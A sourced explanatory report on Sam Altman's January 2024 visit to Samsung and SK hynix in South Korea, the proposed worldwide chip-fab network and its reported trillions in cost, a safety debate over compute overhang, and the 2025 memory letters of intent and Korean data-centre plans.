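# Sam Altman's January 2024 visit to Samsung and SK in South Korea

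## The visit of 25 and 26 January 2024 and how the Korean press reported it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, visited South Korea on 25 and 26 January 2024. He toured a Samsung chip plant at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, and by most accounts met Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, the conglomerate that owns the memory-chip maker SK hynix. The Korean press reported that he stayed about 19 hours. None of the companies said at the time what the meetings were about. Newspapers suggested three subjects: a worldwide network of chip factories that Altman hoped to finance, the supply of memory chips, and the manufacture of processors that OpenAI would design for itself.

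### Why OpenAI needed chips, and what the two Korean firms make

Training a large AI model and running it for millions of users takes far more calculation than ordinary computer processors can do in a reasonable time, so AI companies buy AI accelerators, which are processors built for these calculations. In early 2024 most accelerators were graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. The Korea Herald, in *Will OpenAI, Korean chipmakers team up to take on Nvidia?* (2024), put Nvidia's share of the supply at almost 90 percent and the price of its A100 GPU at $25,000. It also reported that OpenAI alone had bought more than 10,000 units, which would cost more than $250 million at that price. Altman had complained repeatedly that his company could not get enough chips, as Yoolim Lee noted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is meeting the world's top two producers* (Bloomberg, 2024).

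A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia designs its GPUs but relies on a foundry to make them. A foundry is a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest, and Samsung runs the second largest, which is much smaller.

An accelerator also needs memory. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and three companies make most of it: Samsung, SK hynix and America's Micron. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the accelerator, so that data reaches the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. The South Korean news agency Yonhap reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman visits S. Korea to meet with biz leaders* (2024) that Samsung and SK hynix together held more than 90 percent of the HBM market.

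SK hynix is a memory company. Samsung has a memory business, a foundry, and a chip design business called System LSI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses chip collab with Samsung and SK Hynix*. KED Global's *Samsung flexes AI chip muscles ahead of Altman visit* (2024) called Samsung the only company able to supply both the memory for an accelerator and the foundry work. But Samsung was not benefiting much from AI. It had fallen behind SK hynix in HBM, and forecasts put its chip division's 2023 loss at more than 13 trillion won (about $10 billion). On the day Altman landed, SK hynix reported a return to profit after four quarters of losses.

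Altman had already made a public visit to Seoul in June 2023, when he appeared with Korean start-ups and met President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Asia Business Daily reported that he told Yoon AI would increase demand for memory, and that he asked Korean chipmakers such as Samsung and SK hynix to expand production capacity. So seven months before the 2024 visit, Altman had openly raised at least one of the three subjects that the press linked to it.

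### The two days

Reports before the visit described a short, private trip. The Korea Times (2024) wrote on 23 January that Altman would stay for only about six hours, most of them in closed-door meetings. A day later, The Asia Business Daily reported that he would land on the morning of Friday the 26th and set aside one to two hours for Chey and for Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division.

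Altman came a day early. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics-SK Hynix... Altman's Packed 19 Hours*, published on the 26th, gives the fullest itinerary. According to this account, he landed late in the afternoon of Thursday the 25th. He had at first intended to see only executives on this trip and to stay longer on the next one, but then decided to see the plants as well. The Pyeongtaek visit was suddenly moved from 2 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m.

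At Pyeongtaek he went straight into a meeting with Kyung and the heads of all three chip businesses: Choi Si-young of the foundry, Lee Jung-bae of memory and Park Yong-in of System LSI. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Samsung Electronics executives to meet with OpenAI CEO* reported beforehand that Samsung's chief usually brings only a few people from the relevant unit to a business meeting, and read the long list as a sign that OpenAI mattered to the whole division. Tom's Hardware took the same list as a hint that Altman wanted help designing a processor, making it and fitting it with memory. That may be right, but Samsung presumably chose who attended for its side, so the list is better evidence of what Samsung hoped to sell than of Altman's intentions.

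The executives then showed him around the factory. The Korea Times' *Creator of ChatGPT visits Samsung Electronics' chip factory* said Samsung seldom lets outsiders see its production lines. The Pyeongtaek campus covers about 3.9 million square metres, and KED Global reported three working plants there and two more under construction. The lines make DRAM, flash memory for storage, and chips for foundry customers, so the location does little to show which of these Altman had come to see.

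Some hours later Altman met Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive of SK hynix, and either then or later he met Chey. The Korea Herald also wrote that he "reportedly" had dinner with Kyung at the end of the day.

Lee Jae-yong, Samsung Electronics' executive chairman and the most powerful person in the group, did not meet Altman during the visit. The Asia Business Daily wrote that Altman had proposed a meeting but that the two could not find a time because Lee was awaiting the verdict in his first trial. The Korea Times gave the same reason, adding that prosecutors accused Lee of conspiracy over the controversial 2015 merger of two Samsung companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries. The explanation is plausible, but neither newspaper attributed it to Samsung or said why the coming verdict prevented a meeting. An appeal court acquitted Lee on 3 February 2025. He met Altman in Seoul the next day,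 and they discussed Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI chief seeks Korean partners in global AI competition* (2025).

### Where the accounts conflict

The newspapers agree about the morning and disagree about nearly everything after it, above all about where Altman met the SK executives.

The Asia Business Daily reported that Altman met Kwak at SK hynix's Icheon plant in the afternoon and Chey in the evening at a place it did not name. The Korea JoongAng Daily, in a story on the portal Daum News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman arrives in Korea for Samsung, SK meetings*, reported that he met both men at Icheon. The Korea Herald reported that he met both in Seoul in the afternoon. ETNews, a Korean newspaper for the electronics industry, gave the location as the Walkerhill Hotel in Seoul, according to Shaik (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman visits Samsung's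 semiconductor chip plant in Korea*. The Korea Times wrote that it was unclear whether the meeting with Kwak took place at Icheon. Yonhap's dispatch does not resolve the disagreement, because it went out before the SK talks and gave no place for them.

The publication dates slightly favour Seoul, at least for the meeting with Chey, but don't settle the question. Both stories that give Icheon as fact appeared on the 26th, when reporters were probably still working in part from a schedule. The Herald's article, published on the 28th, and Shaik's summary of ETNews, published no later than the 29th, both give Seoul. But the ETNews version, as Shaik relays it, also has Altman arriving on the 26th. That was the abandoned plan and contradicts every other account of the arrival, so the version's details are somewhat suspect. Altman may also have seen Kwak at Icheon and then Chey in Seoul, in which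 case most of the reporters were partly right.

The accounts of the second meeting with Kyung are easier to reconcile. Shaik, again drawing on ETNews, places it at Samsung's headquarters in the Seocho district of Seoul, and the Herald calls it a dinner, which could have been held there.

The reported stay of 19 hours does not fit the itineraries printed around it. The Asia Business Daily reported that Altman landed late on Thursday afternoon and began a 12-hour programme at Pyeongtaek at about 9 a.m. on Friday. The programme would have ended at about 9 p.m., making the stay about 28 hours. The Korea Times reported an arrival on Thursday afternoon and a departure on Friday evening, which also implies a stay longer than 19 hours. Bloomberg's later arrival, on Thursday evening, narrows the gap but does not quite close it. *OpenAI's Altman forges AI alliances with Samsung and SK Hynix*, Fan and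 Chen's report for the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, gave 20 hours. Perhaps the 19-hour figure came from a provisional schedule and newspapers kept repeating it. The evidence supports only a stay of about a day.

The press reports disagree about Altman's route. KED Global reported that he was coming from Taiwan and going on to Japan. The Asia Business Daily cited a report in a Taiwanese newspaper, the *China Times*, that he would go to Korea without visiting TSMC, and two days later wrote that he was considering Taiwan as his next stop. The route mattered to Samsung because TSMC was the obvious alternative for making any chip that OpenAI might want.

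### What the reports rest on

Samsung and SK hynix declined to comment to Bloomberg, and OpenAI did not immediately respond. Samsung and SK would not confirm to The Korea Times that the meetings had taken place. Before the visit, a Samsung official had told the newspaper, "We cannot share specific business schedules of our top management." The closest thing to a statement by a participant is a social media post Kyung wrote on Wednesday, two days before the meeting. In it, he said AI was "fundamentally reshaping the nature of computing". KED Global built a story around the post, but the remarks it quoted were about Samsung's showing at the CES trade fair and did not mention Altman.

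The remaining sources are unnamed, and there are fewer of them than the number of articles suggests. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, and Yonhap on "industry sources". Malay Mail (2024) carried an AFP story that took its account of the Pyeongtaek visit from Yonhap. Tom's Hardware worked from Bloomberg, and Shaik from ETNews. A fact reported in five articles could easily have come from one or two informants.

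The Pyeongtaek tour is nevertheless safe to accept as fact. Bloomberg and Yonhap reported it on the same day, each from its own sources, and both named Pyeongtaek and Kyung. Korean newspapers have since treated it as fact. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Visits Samsung Electronics Pyeongtaek Campus*, for example, mentioned it as background in October 2025, when a group of OpenAI researchers toured the same lines.

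Altman probably met Chey, though the evidence is thinner. The Korea Times (2025) listed a January 2024 meeting in Seoul among the two men's earlier talks. But in *SK Group chairman meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to deepen AI, HBM ties*, Chen and Wang called a July 2025 meeting in San Francisco the third "known" encounter, after June 2024 and February 2025, which leaves out January 2024. SK came closest to confirming the January meeting in October 2025, when SK Group (2025) stated that Chey and Altman had held "multiple meetings" since 2023 and had discussed dedicated chips and infrastructure for AI, but gave no dates. Chen and Wang's omission may be a slip, and the evidence still favours a meeting.

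The evidence about the purpose of the trip is much weaker. Yonhap's sources said that Altman had come to discuss a global network for making AI chips. Bloomberg had reported earlier that month on his efforts to raise billions of dollars for such a network, but it wrote that the goals of the trip were not clear. KED Global called the agenda unknown. The Korea Times led with HBM and the joint development of AI chips. Maeil Business Newspaper expected discussion of chips for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), HBM, chip design, and money for production.

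Most of these stated purposes could have come from reading the foreign press. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman will visit Korea to meet with Samsung, SK*, Jin's Korea JoongAng Daily article of 22 January, drew openly on Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* for the factory plan. A source in the Korean chip industry who had read the same stories would have reached the same conclusion without knowing anything about the meetings. The most specific claim about what Altman said is that he expressed a willingness to buy HBM from both companies. This would fit his request of June 2023, but it appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman explores AI chip collaboration with Samsung and SK*, which repeats an anonymously sourced report from ETNews.

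### Hopes for an alliance

Korean newspapers settled on the phrase "AI semiconductor alliance". The Asia Business Daily wrote that the visit could decide whether Samsung and SK would join one, and the Herald asked in its headline whether OpenAI and the Korean chipmakers would "team up to take on Nvidia". Nobody defined the alliance, which could mean investment in new fabs, a supply contract for memory or a jointly designed processor. Four days after the visit, Fan and Chen wrote in a headline that Altman was forging alliances with both companies, although neither had announced any agreement.

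An alliance against Nvidia was also an odd fit for SK, which had more to lose from it than Samsung did. Jin described SK hynix as a close partner of Nvidia and the exclusive supplier of its next generation of HBM. SK hynix owed its recovery largely to the boom that Nvidia led. It had good reason to sell memory to OpenAI too, but little reason to help weaken its best customer.

Several newspapers treated Samsung and SK as rivals for OpenAI's favour. Industry officials told The Korea Times that the two firms had "competed fiercely behind the scenes" to work with OpenAI. In the same article, the paper took Altman's longer stay as a sign that he meant to examine both firms' technology thoroughly. The Asia Business Daily reported that analysts had suggested the growth of SK Siltron, an SK company that makes silicon wafers, had contributed to Altman's interest in the group.

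The largest hopes were for Samsung's foundry, which was struggling to win orders from big customers such as Apple and Nvidia. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of system semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University and the only outside expert the Herald named, thought Korean chipmakers should use the opportunity to cooperate on HBM or other AI chips. He thought Samsung had the higher potential of the two companies because of its foundry and its advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. An anonymous industry official had more modest expectations, telling the Herald that the two firms would "likely take charge of developing and producing memory chips" if they joined. That would leave the processors, and the large foundry order, to another company.

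Open scepticism was rare. The Korea Times came closest, noting at the end of its report that OpenAI might eventually work with TSMC. In March 2024, Altman spoke to a group of Korean start-ups at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. He called Samsung and SK hynix "fantastic" and said they would "hopefully" work with OpenAI. The Korea JoongAng Daily's account, carried on Daum News as *OpenAI to 'hopefully' partner with Samsung and SK, CEO Sam Altman says*, described the January trip as "highly veiled".

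## The plan for a worldwide network of chip factories, and what became of it

The network of chip factories was the most ambitious subject the press linked to Altman's visit. American reporters had followed the project for two months before he landed in Korea, and it had changed a good deal by then.

### From a chip designer to a network of fabs

In October 2023 Altman went to the Middle East to raise money for a new chip company, Silicon UK reported. Its code name was Tigris. The details come from *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), a Bloomberg story that Fortune published on 19 November, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed him. Its unnamed sources said Tigris would make tensor processing units, a specialised kind of AI accelerator, to undercut Nvidia on price and lower the cost of running ChatGPT. Altman had spoken to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and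 to state funds in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for Tigris and for a separate consumer device, but the story did not mention chip factories.

OpenAI reinstated Altman within days and he went back to the project. By 20 January 2024, he was raising money to build fabs around the world, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, a Bloomberg story by Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) that Fortune carried that day. This was far more expensive than designing chips and leaving the manufacturing to others, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, because a single advanced fab can cost tens of billions of dollars. Altman had talked to SoftBank again and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the G42 talks alone had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion. He believed the industry had to start at once to have enough chips near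 the end of the decade. Ludlow and colleagues listed Intel, TSMC and Samsung as potential partners, and Altman was in Korea five days after Fortune carried the story.

On 8 February, after the visit, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that the project could require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The report's opening, which OODA Loop's *Sam Altman seeks trillions of dollars to reshape business of chips* (2024) reproduces, attributes "several trillion dollars" to people familiar with the matter, but the $5 trillion to $7 trillion range to only one of them.

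### Who would pay, build and buy

The reports agree on the plan's outline. Investors, mostly from the Middle East, would pay for dozens of fabs over several years. Existing foundries would build and run them, because neither OpenAI nor the investors knew how. Power companies would supply the electricity. OpenAI would commit to buying a large share of the chips, and the fabs would sell the rest to other customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion*. Part of the funding might be debt, which presumably made OpenAI's commitment important, because lenders would want assurance that the chips would sell.

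The reports disagree about whether the chipmakers would have to invest. eNCA's *OpenAI chief looking to raise trillions to reshape semiconductor sector* carried an AFP summary in which Middle Eastern money would pay TSMC to build and operate the plants, making TSMC a contractor. HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others* quotes a sentence from the *Journal* that includes chipmakers among the partners who "together would put up money". These would be very different offers for Samsung, whose chip division had just lost billions.

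The fullest account came in September 2024, when the *New York Times* described the plan, citing nine people close to the talks. The text is available as the Oman Observer's *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). In this version, the UAE would fund the fabs, lowering manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC. TSMC would then make more chips for Nvidia, which OpenAI and others would put into new data centres, some of them in the UAE. The project had begun as a rival to Nvidia but would now help it sell more chips. On this evidence, the Korean newspapers that wrote of an alliance against Nvidia were describing something closer to the plan of the previous autumn.

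### What $7 trillion would have bought

Worldwide chip sales in 2023 came to $527 billion, so $7 trillion was more than 13 times the industry's revenue that year. It was also about 70 times the $97 billion that Tom's Hardware said chipmakers would spend on fab equipment in 2024.

Fabs would account for only a small part of the total. According to the *New York Times*, Altman told TSMC executives that it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs "and additional data centers". The same article puts the cost of a fab at up to $43 billion, so 36 would cost at most $1.55 trillion, or 22 percent of the total. At the $20 billion to $30 billion that Tom's Hardware gave for an advanced fab, they would cost between $0.72 trillion and $1.08 trillion. Even if construction costs rose to twice the *Times* figure, fabs would take less than half the money.

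That leaves roughly $5.4 trillion for data centres, the equipment inside them and their power supply. In September 2024 OpenAI proposed American data centres that would each cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips and draw 5 gigawatts. $5.4 trillion would pay for 54 of them, which would draw 270 gigawatts in total. When OpenAI told Japanese officials earlier that year that it was looking for 5 gigawatts, one of them laughed, according to a person familiar with the meeting.

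The arithmetic fits an explanation that Stephanie Palazzolo published a week after the *Journal*'s report, in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*. Altman had privately told people that the figure was the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, in everything from real estate and power to chip manufacturing, rather than the size of a fund he meant to raise.

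His public answers were less clear. When critics objected to the plan's cost and its use of natural resources, he replied that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure, as Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reported. On 21 February, on stage with Intel's chief executive, he dodged a question about the figure. The "kernel of truth", he said in the exchange that Liedtke (2024), in *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*, recorded, was that the world would need far more computing power for AI, but "we are not in a place where we have numbers yet". In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion, and he called the story misinformation, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. (He had joked online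 that it might as well be eight.)

That denial rules out only a $7 trillion fundraising round, which Palazzolo had already ruled out, and leaves open whether Altman used the number as an estimate of the total. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois went further in September, telling the *Times* that the company had never considered "multitrillion-dollar projects" and was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions. But she also said that AI infrastructure worldwide could cost trillions over several decades. Two people briefed on the TSMC conversation said Altman gave the figure there. Most likely, he gave it as an estimate of what everyone together would have to spend, and the early headlines misreported it as a sum he was seeking.

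### Whether anyone could keep the fabs busy

TSMC's executives found the proposal so absurd that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro", according to one of the people who spoke to the *Times*. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said publicly after the company's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, "He is very aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe," as quoted in Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024).

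TSMC had financial reasons for its rude response. Most of a fab's cost is in its buildings and machines, which the owner has to pay for whether or not customers order chips. TSMC wanted its plants at least 80 percent busy and doubted that three dozen new ones could reach that level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. The company's forecasts did not show enough demand for that many. Outside money would have covered some of the risk, but a glut of chips would still have lowered the prices TSMC got at its existing fabs.

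Altman may not have been the only one asking for new chip factories. In February 2024 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that customers, whom he did not name, had stopped talking about tens of thousands of wafers and wanted "three fabs, five fabs, 10 fabs", a request he could "hardly believe", as TechPowerUp (2024) reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in remarks that Quartz published that the world would need fewer computers than a simple projection suggested, because computers would keep getting faster.

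Altman's best answer to both men is in the Fridman interview. He said that demand for phone chips is limited because most people own one phone, so making ten times as many chips would not sell ten times as many phones. He thought computing power would be more like energy, where the amount people use depends on the price. People might reserve expensive computing for uses such as curing cancer, but if it were cheap, they would also have it read their email all day. If he is right, faster chips don't reduce the need for fabs, because they make computing cheaper and people find new uses for it.

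The disagreement therefore depends on how much demand grows as the price falls, and since 2024 the evidence has moved towards Altman. In June 2026 Wei told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet its customers' demand, even with new plants in several countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*. TSMC had less to fear from empty fabs than it thought. But the shortage doesn't show whether 36 extra fabs would have filled up, since many of them would not have opened by 2026. Wei is still sceptical of very large expansion plans. When a shareholder asked about Elon Musk's plan for a "terafab" that would process a million wafers a month, he answered "good luck", according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*.

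### Washington, the Emirates and the Korean talks

The choice of investors caused a separate problem. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42 because of its relationships with blacklisted Chinese companies, including Huawei. BNN Bloomberg (2023) had already reported in November that Prosperity7, a fund controlled by the Saudi state oil company, had sold its stake in Rain, a chip start-up that Altman had backed, after pressure from the US government.

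Altman told some potential partners that he could not go ahead without Washington's approval, according to TechCentral's *Inside Sam Altman's politically charged plan to build AI chips* (2024), a Bloomberg story that mentioned antitrust as well as security concerns. Officials did not dismiss the need for chips. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called the volumes that Altman and other AI executives wanted "mind-boggling", but she was handing out subsidies for American fabs at the time. The *New York Times* account describes a fear among White House officials and congressional leaders that building in the UAE could give China a back door to important technology.

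The same *Times* article reports that "around the same time" as his visit to TSMC, Altman went to South Korea and held talks with Samsung and SK hynix. In the next sentence, it reports that he "soon ran into national security concerns" about the UAE's role, but it does not connect those concerns to the Korean talks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as 'podcasting bro'* reported that the concerns had cut the Korean negotiations short. The *Times* gave no outcome for the Korean talks and stated that talks with chipmakers in general were still going on in September 2024.

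The *Times* article supports the view that the fab plan was on the agenda in Korea. It describes Altman pitching the plan to "computer chip makers in Asia" and presents the Korean trip as part of that campaign. This is better evidence than the anonymous remarks in the Korean press, since nine people close to the discussions contributed to the article. However, the article does not attribute any proposal to the Korean meetings, and Samsung did not respond to the newspaper. The *Times* also wrote that the TSMC visit was Altman's first to a fab of this kind. If so, it came before his tour of Pyeongtaek, which fits KED Global's report that he was arriving from Taiwan.

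### The safety objection

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who took Altman's warnings about AI seriously. In February 2023 he had set out OpenAI's thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. A central idea was "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to far more powerful systems. He argued that a slow takeoff would be safer because people would have time to find problems and adapt.

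He then used this to defend building AGI soon, arguing that shorter timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of computing power much larger than AI developers are using. On this argument, it is better for AGI to arrive while chips are scarce. If the first AGI needs nearly all the chips that exist, its makers cannot quickly build one a hundred times bigger. If they wait, say, ten years while chips improve, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and they could scale it up almost at once, as a commenter explained in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion of the statement on the forum LessWrong.

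The day after the *Journal*'s report, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman was now trying to end the scarcity of chips. More fabs would bring AGI sooner and leave more chips available for whatever followed it, so the plan gave up the safety benefit that was supposed to justify hurrying. OpenAI had even suggested in its statement that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. Altman still held the premise in March 2024, when he told Fridman that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

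The best reply appeared in the LessWrong comments on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, Lovely's repost of the essay. A commenter who had worked on AI accelerators argued that the danger comes from idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into a working AI cluster, capabilities rise gradually and developers see failures as they go. The commenter worried more about a world that neglects AI for 20 years while chips get 256 times cheaper, and then discovers how to use them. Another commenter replied that OpenAI was already racing ahead, so the comparison should instead be between that situation with and without dozens of additional fabs, which would provide more chips for a sudden jump.

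The counter-reply seems right to me​​ on the narrow point.

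## Memory chips: the 2024 talks, the 2025 letters of intent and the 2026 shortage

Of the three subjects, memory is the only one on which OpenAI has since signed letters of intent with both Samsung and SK. It was a slightly odd topic in January 2024, because OpenAI had no chip of its own to pair with the memory.

### How HBM is made, and who buys it

When a chatbot answers a question, the accelerator has to fetch much of the model from memory again for each word or piece of a word, and it can often calculate faster than the data arrives. HBM widens the connection. An ordinary memory module passes 64 bits at a time, while an HBM stack passes 1,024, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4.

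To build a stack, a memory maker etches thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM chip, fills the holes with metal, grinds the chips thin and bonds eight, twelve or sixteen chips on top of one another. The metal columns carry data between the layers. A packaging company (mainly TSMC for Nvidia's GPUs) then mounts several stacks and the processor on a shared piece of silicon covered in fine wiring.

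One bad layer ruins a whole stack, so the maker throws away good chips along with the bad one. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of coming through the process intact, a twelve-layer stack works 89 percent of the time. At 95 percent per layer, it works only 54 percent of the time. These rates are illustrative, since companies don't publish the real ones. Each new design also has to pass the accelerator company's own tests, which can take months. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM.

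Yonhap put the two Korean firms' share of the HBM market at more than 90 percent in January 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) put it at nearly 80 percent by October 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* gave them about 83 percent of HBM revenue in November 2026. If these estimates are comparable, Micron gained some market share after the visit, but a buyer who wants a lot of HBM still has to buy from the Korean firms.

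The company that sells an accelerator normally buys the HBM for it. Nvidia buys it for its own GPUs, and NVIDIA (2025) listed SK hynix's HBM among the things the two companies were developing together. For a custom chip, the buyer is the company that ordered it or the partner that designs it. In early 2024 OpenAI got its HBM already mounted inside Nvidia's products, so it would have had little use for loose stacks. It still had reasons to talk to memory makers, because a shortage of HBM limits how many GPUs Nvidia can sell, and the custom chip and the fab network that Altman had in mind would both have needed memory.

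### From Pyeongtaek to the letters of intent

Chey is next known to have met Altman in June 2024, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The Korea Times' *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won meets with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* later dated the meeting to July, but Chey had posted a photograph of their handshake on 27 June, according to Daum's *SK chief meets with big tech CEOs in US* (2024). Chey took the chief executive of SK Telecom, the group's mobile operator, and a senior SK hynix executive on the trip. The only subject reported in Asia Business Daily's *SK's Chey Tae-won Meets Sam Altman... Expresses Determination to Secure AI Leadership* was trends in AI technology.

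On 4 February 2025 Altman was in Seoul for an event with Korean developers and met the heads of both groups. The Korea Times, citing industry sources, reported that Chey brought Kwak Noh-jung of SK hynix and that they discussed HBM and AI services with Altman. In the afternoon Altman and Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of SoftBank, spent nearly two hours with Lee Jae-yong at Samsung's Seocho building. Rene Haas, who runs the British chip designer Arm, also attended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea, Close to China, Hosts Top Leaders from Korea, US, and Japan*.

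Son then told reporters that the three companies had begun talks about Samsung joining Stargate and would continue them, according to KED Global (2025). Nobody had told reporters what was discussed in January 2024. Stargate, which was two weeks old when Son spoke, gave OpenAI a reason to want memory in bulk. Chey visited Altman again in early July, and the two discussed AI infrastructure, according to industry sources cited by The Korea Times.

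Altman returned to Seoul on 1 October 2025. At Samsung's Seocho office, he signed a letter of intent with Samsung Electronics and three of its sister companies. Jie (2025) reported in *Samsung, SK join Altman's Stargate AI chip project* that Altman signed a letter of intent on memory and a memorandum of understanding on a data centre at SK's headquarters. Altman, Lee and Chey also met President Lee Jae Myung.

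### What the companies announced

Every announcement contained the figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but the companies did not agree on what it measured.

OpenAI (2025) said Samsung and SK hynix planned to increase their output of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung (2025) instead said OpenAI's projected demand could reach "up to" this level, and promised to "contribute" towards it. SK Group described the figure as demand for HBM specifically, and said SK hynix would set up a production system able to meet it. A month later, Chey told a conference that OpenAI had requested 900,000 HBM wafers a month, according to SK Group's *SK hosts SK AI Summit 2025* (2025).

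The figure would be much harder to meet if it meant HBM alone rather than DRAM of every kind. SK Group noted that 900,000 wafers was more than double the whole industry's HBM capacity. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites a Korean newspaper report that SK hynix, the leading HBM maker, could process about 160,000 HBM wafers a month. It would have had to expand that capacity more than fivefold to fill such an order alone. Samsung's wording allows for a mixture, and TrendForce listed graphics memory and low-power DRAM among the products Samsung might supply. A mixture seems likelier, since a data centre also needs plenty of ordinary DRAM.

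The 900,000 figure is also a combined total for Samsung and SK hynix, as OpenAI's wording makes clear. Some reports gave 900,000 for each company, which a reader could easily add up to 1.8 million by mistake.

The 2029 date came from Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's chief policy adviser. Reuters reported him as saying that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. Taken literally, that means 900,000 for the year, or 75,000 a month, a twelfth of the monthly figure the companies announced. He probably meant a monthly rate that OpenAI hoped to reach by then. New Kerala, citing the English service of Maeil Business Newspaper, gives the figure as "per month by 2029".

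It is also unclear exactly what the Korean companies would deliver. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* cited Bloomberg for the claim that OpenAI would receive whole, uncut wafers, and raised the question of who would cut them into chips and stack them. SK hynix's letter was for HBM, which is a finished stack, so the wafers may just be a unit of measurement.

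None of the three announcements included a price, a delivery schedule or a minimum purchase. SK Group left "specific supply volumes and arrangements" to further talks. It also said SK hynix would support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy", which suggests that at least part of the HBM would go to Nvidia. This is consistent with Nvidia's announcement a week earlier that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and supply it with chips.

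No firm purchase contract between OpenAI and either memory maker has since become public. In November 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the figure as "a production target, not a binding order".

### Where the 40 percent comes from

Newspapers often reported that OpenAI had claimed 40 percent of the world's DRAM. Tom's Hardware used estimates that put the world's DRAM capacity at 2.07 million wafer starts per month in 2024 and forecast growth of 8.7 percent, to about 2.25 million, in 2025. The figure of 900,000 wafer starts per month is 43 percent of the 2024 capacity and 40 percent of the 2025 forecast.

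Both calculations compare demand in 2029 with capacity four or five years earlier. The 40 percent figure would be right only if OpenAI had wanted all 900,000 wafers a month at once, from existing fabs. If capacity kept growing by 8.7 percent a year, it would reach about 3.14 million wafers a month in 2029, and OpenAI's share would be 29 percent. Adding 900,000 wafers a month of new capacity to the 2025 total gives almost the same share, and may be closer to what OpenAI meant by an "accelerated capacity rollout". Even 29 percent would be a very large share for one customer.

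### The Korean data centres

The same day's agreements also covered data centres in Korea, in even more tentative language. OpenAI agreed with the science ministry to "evaluate opportunities" outside the Seoul area, with SK Telecom to "explore" building one centre, and with three Samsung companies to "assess" further capacity. Samsung also planned to develop floating data centres with its shipbuilding and construction arms. Floating centres would save land and cooling costs but are technically difficult to build.

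Kim Yong-beom was more definite, saying that OpenAI planned joint ventures for two centres with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, according to Reuters. New Kerala reported that one would be built with Samsung SDS, the group's IT company, in Pohang on the east coast, and the other with SK Telecom in South Jeolla Province in the southwest. Twenty megawatts is tiny by industry standards. Each of the American data centres OpenAI proposed in 2024 would have drawn 250 times as much.

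Eleven months later, on 9 September 2026, Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference that the project was taking longer than expected, as Ahn (안, 2026) reported in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'* for the Korean news site iNews24. Kim said technology was moving so fast that the data centre OpenAI now needed differed somewhat from the one it had pictured the previous October. He said talks were continuing and he hoped to have good news soon.

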